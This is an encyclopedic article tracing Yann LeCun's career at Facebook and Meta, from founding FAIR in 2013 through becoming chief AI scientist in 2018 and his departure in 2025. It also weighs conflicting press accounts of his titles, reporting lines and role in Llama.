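# Yann LeCun at Facebook and Meta: from founding director of FAIR to chief AI scientist, 2013 to 2025

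## How Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 and what the director of FAIR did

Yann LeCun, a French-born computer scientist, joined Facebook in December 2013. He founded its laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and directed it until January 2018, when he became the company's chief AI scientist. Facebook was renamed Meta in 2021, and LeCun was still chief AI scientist when he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, a short biography, dates his time as director 2013 to 2017 and his time as chief AI scientist 2018 to 2025.

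Press reports often conflate LeCun's jobs as director of FAIR and chief AI scientist. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025), for instance, dates his appointment as chief AI scientist to 2013. This error hides a change in his work, since he managed the lab as director but not as chief AI scientist.

### LeCun and deep learning

LeCun trained in Paris as an electrical engineer, then earned a doctorate in computer science there in 1987. He went to the University of Toronto as a postdoc, and in 1988 he moved to New Jersey to work at AT&T Bell Laboratories. He became head of image processing research at AT&T Labs in 1996 and a professor at New York University (NYU) in 2003, according to Meta's biography of him, *Yann LeCun*. At Bell Labs he developed his best-known invention, the convolutional network, a program that searches for the same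 small patterns at every position in an image and combines what it finds into larger ones. AT&T used it to read cheques. By the late 1990s the system was reading about 20 percent of all cheques written in the United States, according to an NYU figure cited in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (AFP, 2013). In 2018 LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

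The three men won it for deep learning. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. During training, the network receives an example, such as a photograph, and predicts what it shows. Backpropagation, which LeCun helped to develop, then works backwards from the error to estimate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the predictions become good. "Deep" refers to the stacking of the units in layers. In an image network, the first layers learn to respond to edges, later ones to simple shapes, and the last to whole objects such as dogs or people. With older methods, experts had to choose by hand which features of the data the software should use.

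For most of LeCun's career, few researchers favored this approach. That changed in 2012, when Hinton and two graduate students entered a network much like LeCun's cheque reader in the main contest for image recognition. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), their program named the object in a picture within five guesses about 85 percent of the time, more than ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. Google bought their company, and other large technology firms started their own deep learning projects.

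### Why Facebook wanted a lab

Facebook wanted to use deep learning to choose which posts to show its users. The average user could have seen some 1,500 updates from friends and pages, and the company's existing software cut these to the 30 to 60 it rated most important. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, wanted that selection to improve as the volume of posts grew, and he also had in mind software that would help people organise their photographs. Salon's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, described these plans on 20 September. It also quoted the head of a small AI company on why the big firms were suddenly spending money on deep learning. He said that a new technique for understanding images or text had typically brought a gain of a fraction of a percent, while deep learning was bringing 30 percent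 or more.

Facebook had never had a research laboratory. Its engineers worked on products and on technology that would be useful soon. Two things seem to have led the company to consider longer-term research. According to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and his senior colleagues were reviewing Facebook's first decade in 2013 and asking what would sustain it for the next ten or twenty years. Around September, the company also hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a former student of LeCun's, from Google Brain, Google's deep learning team. LeCun told The Daily Beast in December 2013 that Ranzato quickly got very good results on problems Facebook cared about, and that these impressed Zuckerberg enough to make him think of a research lab devoted to AI.

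### The recruitment

LeCun gave the fullest account of his hiring in an interview that the NYU Center for Data Science published soon afterwards. He had been the centre's founding director. He said Facebook first called him and Bengio for advice on how to get into deep learning, not to offer him a job.

That call led to a conversation with Schroepfer. Facebook asked LeCun whether he would be interested in joining, and he declined. He said he was happy at NYU and saw himself as an academic in the long term. He also said that he could not pursue some of his interests, such as computational neuroscience and robotics, in industry, and that he did not want to move from New York. Facebook then asked him for the names of other good people, and he gave several.

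Zuckerberg then told LeCun by telephone that he wanted to create a research lab, and LeCun repeated that he would not leave NYU or New York. Some time later, LeCun visited Facebook while on a trip to California and talked with Zuckerberg in person. He came away convinced that Zuckerberg wanted an advanced research lab with "very, very ambitious goals". Facebook had accepted that he would stay at NYU part-time and remain in New York. The company's office at 770 Broadway was just up the street from the university, which made the arrangement easier.

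The two conditions in the 2013 interview are the same as LeCun's original objections. He had declined twice before Facebook met them, which suggests that they were real conditions and that he was not bargaining for anything else. This is only LeCun's account, however, and it does not include Zuckerberg's or Schroepfer's version. When he retold the story to Popular Science two years later, he instead emphasized that Zuckerberg had offered him "pretty much" carte blanche and expected him to build the best AI research lab in the world.

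It is less clear whether open publication was a third condition. The 2013 interview does not mention it, and later accounts present it as part of LeCun's plan for the lab. He told Popular Science that a lab needs ambitious long-term goals to attract the best people, that it must give them some freedom, and that it has to be very open about its research. The Next Web (2020) likewise reports that he had a free hand to organise the lab and immediately made open research central to his plans. He may well have raised the point before he signed, but Facebook would have had little reason to resist, and if it was a condition, it was probably the easiest one to grant. In September 2013, before the company announced LeCun's appointment, Srinivas Narayanan, an engineering manager helping to assemble its AI team, had already said that the team would make its more general research public. LeCun himself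 said that openness "lined up" with the company's philosophy.

### The announcement of 9 December 2013

Zuckerberg took the unusual step of attending the main academic conference on neural networks. The Conversation reported that week that he held a small reception there for leading researchers the night before the news became public, and spent the rest of his time recruiting. LeCun posted the news on his Facebook page on Monday 9 December. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reproduced the post, in which LeCun wrote that he had accepted "the position of director of this new lab". He added that he would stay at NYU as a part-time professor, continuing his research and teaching, and that the lab was hiring.

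The wording shows that LeCun was not chief AI scientist from the start. The Simons Foundation's biography *Yann LeCun*, written while he held that title, also states that he became "Director of AI Research" in late 2013.

Facebook planned to build the lab at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California, at its London office, and in New York. The spread made it easier for researchers to join without moving. LeCun said New York also made sense because many Europeans who would never move to California would move there, and because the city already had people with industrial research experience whom he could recruit.

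Facebook also formed a partnership with NYU's Center for Data Science for joint research in data science, machine learning and AI, as MediaPost's *Facebook Taps NYU's LeCun To Lead AI Lab* (2013) reported from LeCun's post. LeCun stepped down as the centre's director, and the mathematician Raghu Varadhan became interim director. LeCun kept his NYU laboratory, with its students and postdocs, but expected it to focus more on principles and less on applications.

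Only LeCun's NYU post was part-time, though at least one early report, Business Insider's *Facebook Just Hired A Man Who Teaches Computers To Think*, described both jobs that way. By the summer of 2015 he was at NYU one day a week, according to MIT Technology Review, so FAIR took up most of his working time.

### Who founded FAIR

Whether LeCun founded the lab depends partly on what existed before he came. By 20 September 2013 Facebook had a group of eight people, known inside the company as the AI team, who had just started work on deep learning. Zuckerberg told investors in October that the company had formed a group in September "to do world-class artificial intelligence research". Business Insider accordingly presented LeCun as the man Facebook hired to run a lab it had already announced in September.

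That reading is partly right, but it uses the word "lab" loosely. The September team's task combined product work and general research. LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that his own assignment was "creating a research lab from scratch", and if his account to The Daily Beast is right, Ranzato's work for Facebook came before the decision to have a lab. It seems fairest to treat the AI team as the lab's forerunner. Zuckerberg and Schroepfer decided to create the lab, then picked LeCun to lead it.

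Other people have also been credited with founding or leading the lab. In December 2013, The Conversation named LeCun and Rob Fergus, a fellow NYU professor who specialized in computer vision, as the leaders of the new labs. Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*, written when Fergus returned to head FAIR in 2025, credits him with helping LeCun found it and dates the founding to 2014. Tech:NYC's biography *Serkan Piantino* calls Piantino, who had led Facebook's New York engineering office, a co-founder of Facebook AI Research. Tech:NYC is a trade group and Piantino sits on its board, so the biography is weak evidence that he co-founded the lab. Finkle's *Saved by the Spell* gives his post as director of engineering for FAIR, which is better established and places him in the lab's management.

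News reports differ on whether LeCun founded or co-founded the lab. Quartz wrote in 2018 that he founded it. An Associated Press story that Fortune carried in April 2025 credits "a group that included" him, and the San Mateo Daily Journal says he co-founded it. The disagreement is mostly about how much credit the word "founded" implies. The Dartmouth and Simons Foundation biographies both call him the "founding director". The evidence from 2013 supports this narrower description, since LeCun was the first person to hold the post and built the lab up from very little.

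### What the director decided

LeCun built up FAIR mostly by hiring. His long career helped, because deep learning was a small field and he knew nearly everyone in it. In November 2014 he brought in Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory and an old Bell Labs colleague, as a consultant. Léon Bottou, who had written neural network software with LeCun as early as 1987, joined from Microsoft Research in March 2015. LeCun particularly wanted people who worked on language. "I've hired all the people working on this that I could," he told MIT Technology Review.

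By 2015 the lab had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers, according to Popular Science. About 20 of them worked with LeCun in New York, a similar number in Menlo Park, and about five in Paris, where FAIR had opened an office in June to collaborate with INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. LeCun had persuaded the company to open there, according to Fortune (2025). London was no longer on the list of sites. MIT Technology Review put the total at 50 researchers that August, with plans to grow to 100.

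As FAIR grew, other researchers also split their time between the lab and a university, an arrangement LeCun had negotiated for himself. In Facebook (2018), an announcement of new academic collaborations that he wrote a few months after stepping down as director, LeCun described the arrangement as common across the lab. He and Fergus divided their time with NYU, Joelle Pineau with McGill University in Montreal, and Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra with Georgia Tech.

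He also set a long-term research agenda. When he took the job, he told The Daily Beast about some nearer-term uses for the work, such as placing advertisements and analysing the content of images and video. By 2015 he was talking mainly about common sense. Software of the time could not infer, as a person would, that when someone picks up a bottle and leaves the room, the bottle leaves too. One of the lab's attempts at the problem was the memory network, a neural network with a separate store for facts, so that new data would not overwrite the old. After researchers gave it a much simplified plot summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, it could answer questions about where the ring was at a given point. LeCun thought the biggest obstacle was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns by observing the world without labelled data, and he acknowledged that the lab did not yet have even a basic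 principle to build on.

While still director, LeCun said in Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* that he did not think Facebook's leadership had expected quick results. But in June 2014, Facebook published a face recognition system that was more than 97 percent accurate and later powered the site's automatic photo tagging. The lab also worked on representing every post, photograph and user as a list of numbers, so that software could measure how alike two items were or how likely a person was to care about one.

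FAIR had a policy of almost complete openness. LeCun told Popular Science that "pretty much everything we do is published" and that the lab released much of its code. As early as May 2014, he told Reddit users that Facebook was using Torch, a free software library for building neural networks, in many of its projects and would contribute to the public version. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects his replies. He saw openness as a help in recruitment, but he also believed that machine intelligence was too hard a problem for any one company, even a large one, and that progress would have to come from the whole research community.

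LeCun had already run a department at AT&T, which gave him a model for managing FAIR. He said in the same Reddit session that his job there had been to let people like Vapnik get on with their research "with minimal friction and distraction". A boss at Bell Labs had told him never to compete with the people in his own group and to hire only people smarter than himself. At FAIR, Bottou led the language researchers and Fergus the vision researchers, and there was also a director of engineering, so others must have done much of the daily supervision. LeCun was still responsible for both running the lab as an organisation and setting its research direction, two responsibilities that Facebook later separated.

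LeCun most likely reported to Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, though the evidence is circumstantial. Schroepfer had negotiated with him, welcomed him publicly on the day of the announcement and spoke about the lab's work at company events. When Facebook put a new executive over AI in 2018, that person reported to the chief technology officer. The Californian members of FAIR sat close to both Schroepfer and Zuckerberg.

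### Why Applied Machine Learning was a separate group

LeCun directed only part of Facebook's AI work. A second group, Applied Machine Learning (AML), put the technology into products. Its Language Technology team, for example, ran the translation service, which by 2015 had 330 million users and covered 493 directions, counting English to French and French to English separately. The team collaborated with FAIR but developed and deployed its software independently.

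Facebook had no Applied Machine Learning group (AML) when LeCun arrived, and he told Communications of the ACM that he had pushed for its creation. He had seen research and applied groups work well together at AT&T and wanted the same at Facebook. An applied group would serve the company and also protect FAIR's long-term projects, because a research lab without one will eventually have to turn its results into products itself.

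LeCun said AML then became "a victim of its own success". It was building platforms that let other teams use machine learning in their own products, and so many teams wanted them that the group drifted away from FAIR. To correct this, Facebook had recently begun moving much of the everyday AI work into the product groups at the time of the interview, so that AML could return to advanced development closer to research. In computer vision, he said, the two groups worked very closely and exchanged ideas quickly. When a line of research had no obvious product, FAIR first kept it to itself for a few years.

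AML did not report to LeCun. He had argued for it and his lab supplied it with ideas, but he had no authority over what it built. Its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, came from the advertising side of the company, where he had used machine learning to make sponsored posts more relevant and had given engineers without AI training the means to use it. According to Levy's *Inside Facebook's AI Machine*, he hesitated over the new job because he was not sure that what had worked for advertisements would work for the rest of Facebook. Below the chief technology officer, no one had authority over both groups until Facebook hired Jérôme Pesenti in January 2018.

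## What changed in January 2018 when LeCun became chief AI scientist

On 23 January 2018, Quartz reported that LeCun was stepping down as head of FAIR to become Facebook's chief AI scientist, and that Jérôme Pesenti, an outside executive, would take over both FAIR and AML. Both men confirmed the change on their Facebook pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook*. Most reports said Pesenti was succeeding LeCun in the same job. LeCun objected, and he was largely right, although the reorganisation did put a manager between him and the chief technology officer.

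### The reporting lines before and after

Before the change, LeCun led FAIR, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led AML, and both reported to Schroepfer, the CTO. LeCun told Quartz that "AML and FAIR were reporting to the CTO", which is much better evidence of who managed him than anything from 2013.

Afterwards, LeCun and Quiñonero Candela reported to Pesenti, who held the new post of vice president of AI and reported to Schroepfer. In a 2020 interview with Turck in *Facebook as an AI company*, Pesenti called Schroepfer his boss and Zuckerberg Schroepfer's boss.

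A Facebook spokesman gave CNBC a slightly different version, saying that "several leaders" from FAIR would report to Pesenti, along with the head of AML (Aiello, *Facebook hires the scientist who helped build IBM Watson*). LeCun was therefore probably not the only person at FAIR who reported to the new vice president.

LeCun explained the change by saying that Schroepfer "no longer has the bandwidth" to look after AI. Facebook was building more of its systems on deep learning, and it needed one person to oversee research and development and connect them with products. This explanation is plausible, because by then many of the site's main features depended on AI and the company was being heavily criticized for fake news and extremist material on its site. Frier (2018), in *Facebook Names Former IBM Watson Executive as Head of AI Group*, noted that Facebook wanted software to find and remove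 prohibited photos and videos before users complained about them. She thought the choice of an experienced manager might mean more emphasis on applying the research.

Much of AML also moved into Facebook's infrastructure division. These engineers had already been working with the division to make sure the company's servers could translate, tag and rank fast enough. The people who stayed in AML were to work more closely with FAIR on long-term projects and bring its research into Facebook, Instagram and the virtual reality company Oculus. This addressed LeCun's complaint that AML was drifting away from FAIR.

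### Who Jérôme Pesenti was

Pesenti had co-founded Vivisimo, which IBM bought. There he led development of the Watson platform, IBM's best-known AI product, and was chief technology officer of the Big Data group. He then became chief executive of BenevolentTech, the technology arm of BenevolentAI, a British startup that used machine learning to look for new drugs for conditions such as motor neurone disease. He also ran the startup's newly opened New York office, according to City A.M.'s *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI*.

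LeCun said Facebook chose Pesenti for his expertise in research, management and product development. Statt's *Facebook AI chief Yann LeCun is stepping aside* cites a person familiar with the decision, who similarly pointed to Pesenti's experience in a large organisation like IBM and his appreciation for research. LeCun had run a research department at AT&T and then FAIR, but he had not been responsible for a company's products.

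Pesenti's remit was also much wider than LeCun's had been, and FAIR was only one part of it. On taking the job, he said he would keep advancing AI research and help make Facebook's products "more intelligent, useful and meaningful". On FAIR's fifth anniversary in December 2018, Facebook described the lab as part of a larger AI organisation that covered everything from fundamental research to technology development.

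### What the chief AI scientist did

LeCun gave up the daily management of FAIR. He kept control of its research direction, according to every account from January 2018. Quartz reported this after interviewing him, and a Facebook spokesman told Frier that LeCun would still "set the scientific agenda for the group". Schroepfer added the vaguer duty of fostering "the best culture in the industry for researchers".

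The three posts compare as follows:

| | Director of FAIR | Chief AI scientist | Vice president of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | LeCun, from December 2013 | LeCun, from January 2018 | Pesenti, from January 2018 |
| Answered to | Schroepfer | Pesenti, at first | Schroepfer |
| Managed | FAIR | Not responsible for daily management | FAIR and AML, each with its own leaders |
| Decided | FAIR's research direction, hiring and organisation | FAIR's research direction | AI strategy across the company |

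Managing FAIR had become a large job by the time LeCun gave it up. Quartz put the lab at roughly 100 staff in six locations, while Statt reported around 130 researchers. Telecompaper's *Facebook hires IBM exec to lead AI research division* (2018) also gave 130, apparently based on what Facebook had told TechCrunch. The higher figure is probably better, since Quartz was rounding and also wrote in the same article that LeCun had managed "more than a hundred researchers". By either count, FAIR had at least doubled in size since the summer of 2015.

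The Paris lab had 30 people of 12 nationalities, and Facebook had just announced that it would double the staff to 60 and increase the number of doctoral students there from 10 to 40. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?*, the expansion would cost €10 million and be completed in 2022.

LeCun's authority over research seems to have been limited to FAIR, although the title "chief AI scientist" suggests the whole company. In July 2025, when Meta appointed a chief scientist for another lab, he called himself "Chief Scientist for FAIR" and said that the role had always concerned long-term research and "the next AI paradigms", according to Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*. By then he had a reason to distinguish his work from the newcomer's, but the description fits what Facebook announced in 2018.

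In 2018, LeCun listed "AI strategy" among his duties in a Facebook post quoted by City A.M. Schroepfer, however, said that Pesenti would "co-ordinate and drive our AI strategy across the entire company". The two statements are compatible if LeCun advised on strategy and Pesenti was in charge of it. This was probably the arrangement, since Pesenti had both FAIR and AML under him and LeCun had neither.

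Reports conflict over whether LeCun gave up his public advocacy for AI. Quartz reported that he was "quite happy to hand that over", and listed managing researchers and being an AI evangelist among the things he meant. But LeCun wrote in his own post that he was now focusing on "scientific direction, AI strategy, and external 'evangelism'".

LeCun's post is a better source than the Quartz article, which quoted only his words about handing something over. The list of duties was the reporter's paraphrase, so LeCun may have been talking about management alone. Statt also expected him to continue as an advocate. The week before the announcement, LeCun had attacked the people behind Sophia, a humanoid robot, on Twitter for presenting it as true AI, and he had often complained about news stories that illustrated AI with pictures of the Terminator. He also continued to represent FAIR in public,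 and in July 2018 he wrote the Facebook announcement of a new lab in Pittsburgh and of senior appointments in Seattle, London and Menlo Park.

### When LeCun stopped being director

LeCun's post suggests that FAIR's management had changed before January 2018, probably in the second half of 2017. He wrote in late January that Pesenti "is not replacing me as director of FAIR", that FAIR remained a separate entity with its own management, and that this management "was actually changed several months ago". He said his own role had become that of a chief AI scientist.

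Dartmouth's biography, which ends his directorship in 2017, fits this account. So does the spokesman's remark about "several leaders", which implies that others at FAIR already had management responsibilities. A French journal still introduced him as director in an interview that year, *Apprendre aux machines a penser* (LeCun, 2017), and the interviewer said he had led the lab for four years, so a change early in 2017 is unlikely.

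Facebook's own statements suggest that LeCun remained director until January 2018. The spokesman told CNBC that LeCun was leaving the post, and Schroepfer said that with Pesenti handling "day to day management across AML and FAIR", LeCun would now be able to concentrate fully on research. The Associated Press also reported, in a story that Fortune carried in 2025, that he stepped down as director in 2018.

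The change most likely came in two steps. During the second half of 2017, other people at FAIR took over much of the daily management. In January 2018, Facebook hired Pesenti to oversee both FAIR and AML, and announced LeCun's new title. If so, LeCun stopped doing most of the director's work in late 2017, and January 2018 is the best date for the official end of his directorship and the start of his new post.

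It is harder to establish who managed FAIR in between. LeCun named no new director in the passage that City A.M. quoted, and the press named only Pesenti. The lab did have local heads. McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence at McGill* records that Joelle Pineau headed the Montreal lab, which Facebook had announced in September 2017. XPRIZE's undated biography *Antoine Bordes* describes Bordes as manager of the Paris lab. By July 2018, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher from Berkeley, had arrived to lead FAIR in Menlo Park.

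A group of leaders like these may have run FAIR without a single director, but there is no direct evidence of this. Meta's later biography *Joelle Pineau* gives her title as "co-managing director", which confirms that the company came to treat managing the lab as a separate job from LeCun's. The biography does not date her appointment.

LeCun was later less precise about how long he held each job. In the LinkedIn post confirming his departure, he counted five years as founding director and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Fortune repeated these figures. By the dates above, he was director for a little over four years and chief AI scientist for almost eight. He may have counted every calendar year from 2013 to 2017 as a year in the first job. In January 2026 he gave MIT Technology Review a more accurate figure, saying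 he had run FAIR for "four or five years".

None of these accounts supports the common claim that LeCun became chief AI scientist in 2013, which ActuIA and *Meta’s star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup* both repeat. The mistake may come from Meta's biography, which calls him chief AI scientist for FAIR, "joining Facebook in December 2013". Both details are correct, but a reader could easily mistake the date he joined for the date he took the title.

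### Whether the change was a demotion

Some of the arguments for calling this a demotion are sound. LeCun stopped managing more than a hundred people, and in most companies the size of a manager's staff is a rough measure of his standing. He also moved further from Zuckerberg, with both Schroepfer and Pesenti now between them instead of Schroepfer alone.

LeCun had never been in charge of company-wide AI strategy, so the argument that an outsider took it away from him is weaker. Schroepfer had previously done the work that Pesenti took on across the two groups, and the spokesman told CNBC that the vice presidency was new. Facebook could presumably have offered LeCun that larger job instead of giving it to Pesenti. But LeCun was passed over only if he wanted the job, and nothing he said then or later suggests that he did.

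Quartz and Statt both reported that LeCun also took part in the search for Pesenti. This is fairly good evidence that he accepted the change, but it does not show that it was his idea, since a company might well consult a prominent scientist about his next manager even if he did not want one.

His dislike of management is more persuasive. In January 2018 he told Quartz that his expertise lay in setting research goals and working with scientists on new techniques. He said the same eight years later, when he had left Meta and no longer needed to defend its decisions, so the 2018 remark was probably more than what anyone says after losing a management job. *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager* quotes him telling MIT Technology Review, "I kind of hated being a director." He added that he could manage people but did not like it, and that he was not good at managing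 their careers.

LeCun later made a similar choice at AMI Labs, the startup he founded after Meta. He became executive chairman and left the job of chief executive to Alex LeBrun, a former Meta colleague. He could have run the company himself, so it seems reasonable to believe him about FAIR.

Analytics India Magazine suggested less flattering reasons for the reorganisation. It pointed to criticism of Facebook over fake advertisements and misinformation, and to the failure of M, a text-based assistant that relied partly on human workers and reached only a small number of users in California. Facebook had closed M earlier that January, and LeCun had described the language research behind it as FAIR's biggest project. Moderating content was not LeCun's job, and although the timing of M's closure is suggestive, the magazine offered no evidence that anyone at Facebook blamed him for M.

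LeCun therefore moved down a level in the chain of command, and "demotion" is accurate in that sense. But the evidence is against the idea that Facebook took his job away because it was dissatisfied with him. He gave up the part of the job he liked least and kept the part he cared about, under a manager he had helped to choose.

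## Whom LeCun reported to, and what he decided, from 2018 to early 2025

Between January 2018 and early 2025, LeCun reported first to Pesenti, then to Andrew Bosworth, who had succeeded Schroepfer as chief technology officer, and finally to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Throughout this period, his formal job was to set FAIR's long-term research direction while other people managed the lab. The company changed much more than his job did, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

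| Period | LeCun's manager | Who managed FAIR | LeCun's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to June 2022 | Pesenti | Several leaders under Pesenti, later including Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes | FAIR's research direction |
| June 2022 to January 2024 | Bosworth (starting date not reported) | Pineau and Bordes, then Pineau alone from some point in 2023 | FAIR's research direction, and advice on releasing Llama 2 |
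| January 2024 to mid-2025 | Cox | Pineau, then Rob Fergus | FAIR's long-term research |

### Pesenti's organisation

In his 2020 interview with Turck, Pesenti said his team did three things. It helped the product groups with large problems, such as moderating posts and ranking what users saw. It built software tools, above all PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks. It also did research, with FAIR responsible for fundamental work and a separate team for applied work. Most of Facebook's machine learning engineers worked in the product groups, but Pesenti said most of the AI research took place under him.

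Turck had read that FAIR had 300 researchers in eight offices, and Pesenti accepted that as a rough figure but would not give an exact number. That was more than twice as many researchers as when LeCun gave up managing the lab.

LeCun's full title was vice president and chief AI scientist, so he had the same nominal rank as Pesenti, although he reported to him. Pesenti told Turck that LeCun was "still very involved" in the team's research. Managers can be expected to say such things about famous colleagues in public, so the remark is little evidence of what LeCun decided.

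Pesenti described going "all in on openness and open source" as a strategy he had adopted himself, with the support of Schroepfer and Zuckerberg. LeCun had made openness FAIR's policy when he was its director, but by 2020 Pesenti was deciding the matter for the whole AI organisation, including FAIR. The change probably made little practical difference at the time, because the two men agreed. Pesenti named LeCun and Pineau among the people at Facebook who cared most about reproducibility, which means publishing enough about a system for others to repeat the result.

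### The move to Reality Labs in June 2022

Meta broke up Pesenti's organisation on 2 June 2022. In the post announcing the change (Meta, 2022), Bosworth wrote that Pesenti had drawn up the plan himself after concluding that a central AI group struggled to work closely enough with the products. Facebook had created Pesenti's job in 2018 partly to connect research with products, so his conclusion was close to an admission that the arrangement had not worked as hoped. Pesenti left in mid-June.

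Most of his teams went to the parts of the company that used their work. For example, the teams that improved recommendations and advertising joined product engineering, and the Responsible AI team joined Social Impact. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* explains that Responsible AI tried to reduce bias in the company's models, and that Quiñonero Candela, the former head of AML, took charge of it in 2018 and left in 2021.

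FAIR had no obvious product group to join. Meta put it in the research arm of Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, and said FAIR's mission would not change.

Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) reported that LeCun would "remain in his current role". In his post, Bosworth named Pineau, Bordes and LeCun as FAIR's leaders, without saying how they divided the work. LeCun had not headed the lab for more than four years, and Bosworth's post did not reappoint him. The Decoder nevertheless took the post to mean that he would continue to head the lab, with Pineau and Bordes leading it alongside him.

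Pineau received the one new company-wide responsibility, which was to head a group of AI leaders from across Meta that would assess the company's progress in AI. LeCun would have been the natural choice if his title had carried authority over all of Meta's AI. He may not have wanted more meetings, but the choice of Pineau fits his later description of himself as chief scientist for FAIR.

Heath wrote in *Inside Meta’s big AI reorg* that LeCun and Pineau had both reported to Bosworth until the next reorganisation, in January 2024. He did not say when this began, but it may well have been June 2022, when Pesenti's position disappeared. Neither Bosworth's post nor the Axios report named LeCun's new manager, and FAIR's place in Reality Labs does not show who it was, because a chief scientist does not necessarily report to the head of the division that houses his lab.

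At some point before 2024, then, LeCun went back to reporting directly to the chief technology officer, as he had when he was director, without the layer of management that Facebook had put above him in 2018.

Bosworth does not seem to have supervised FAIR closely. Zuckerberg told Heath that the lab had "operated pretty independently" and might not have called itself part of Reality Labs. He did not think its leaders went to Bosworth's staff meetings. Zuckerberg was playing down the effect of moving FAIR out of the division, so he had some reason to make the old connection sound loose. Still, his account agrees with Meta's promise in 2022 not to change the lab's mission.

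### The GenAI unit and Pineau's sole leadership

ChatGPT is based on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text and can then write its own. Several big laboratories had similar systems by early 2022 but treated them as experiments until ChatGPT's success made them a commercial priority.

Meta responded by creating GenAI, a product group for generative AI, which Zuckerberg announced on 27 February 2023. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who had come from Apple in 2020, led the group and reported to Cox, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the group would bring together dozens of employees from teams across the company.

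The unit was separate from FAIR and initially had a different chain of command. Al-Dahle reported to Cox, the chief product officer, while LeCun and Pineau reported to Bosworth, the chief technology officer. A disagreement between research and product development might therefore have had to go up to Cox and Bosworth to be settled, and perhaps to Zuckerberg.

Pineau became FAIR's sole head in the same year. The Associated Press story that Fortune carried in April 2025 says she began directing the division in 2023, but gives no month. Bosworth still listed Bordes beside her in June 2022, and Heath named only Pineau as the vice president leading FAIR in January 2024. It is unclear exactly when Bordes left.

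### The move under Chris Cox in January 2024

On 17 January 2024, Cox told employees in an internal note that FAIR was joining his product organisation. Heath obtained the note and wrote that LeCun and Pineau would now report to Cox. PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring* reported the same change, so this is the best-documented of LeCun's reporting lines after 2018.

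*Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) described the change as a merger of FAIR and GenAI, and compared it to Google's decision to combine its two main AI labs. Meta's executives described a more limited change. Cox wrote about moving the two groups "closer together", and Zuckerberg told Heath he was "bringing them adjacent". The executives seem to have been right. *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (Axios, 2025) reported that FAIR stayed outside both of the new teams when Cox divided the company's AI product work between them in May 2025.

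Zuckerberg said the move was Bosworth's idea. The executives had been discussing how to align the two groups' research plans, and Bosworth suggested that Cox coordinate them himself so that questions would not have to go through both men.

In his note, Cox also set the combined research effort a goal of making Llama, Meta's family of large language models, "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single system that can do most of the mental work a person can. The goal marked a large change in the company's ambitions. Kahn recalled that Pesenti, while running Meta's AI organisation, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble".

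The new goal put LeCun in an awkward position. He thought AGI might be possible eventually but was a long way off, and he did not believe that language models alone would lead to human-level intelligence. He now reported to the executive responsible for Llama, but he did not have to work on it and continued to concentrate on world models. These systems learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, so that they can predict the results of an action and plan ahead.

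The scientific vision for FAIR's world-model project was largely LeCun's, but he did not lead the project, just as he did not lead the lab. In 2026, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said that Pineau had led the project until she left, and that Zuckerberg and Bosworth had supported it. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported the conversation.

On 1 April 2025, Pineau announced that she would leave Meta at the end of May, after eight years. She did not name a successor. Meta later brought back Rob Fergus to run FAIR. LeCun stayed on as chief scientist and, as SiliconANGLE later confirmed, reported to Cox until that summer.

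### Whether LeCun ran Llama

LeCun did not run Llama, although some press reports say he did. According to Inc.'s *Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026), Zuckerberg "tapped him to lead the development" of the models, and LeCun agreed on condition that they be open source and free. Landymore wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* that Zuckerberg had ordered LeCun to develop a language model.

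Both articles rely on an interview LeCun gave the Financial Times, but it does not support them. Heikkilä wrote in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* that Meta's leadership decided to put everything into Llama after ChatGPT appeared, and that Zuckerberg created a generative AI unit to speed up the work. The passage mentions LeCun only as insisting on an open release. Heikkilä did not write that Zuckerberg asked LeCun to lead anything, or that LeCun accepted such a request on conditions.

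The supposed condition may come from another part of the same interview, where LeCun told Heikkilä that he had made open publication a condition of joining Facebook in 2013, alongside the two about NYU and California. This is easily confused with his later argument about Llama. His statement also makes it more likely that he did set this condition, though he was recalling the negotiation some twelve years later.

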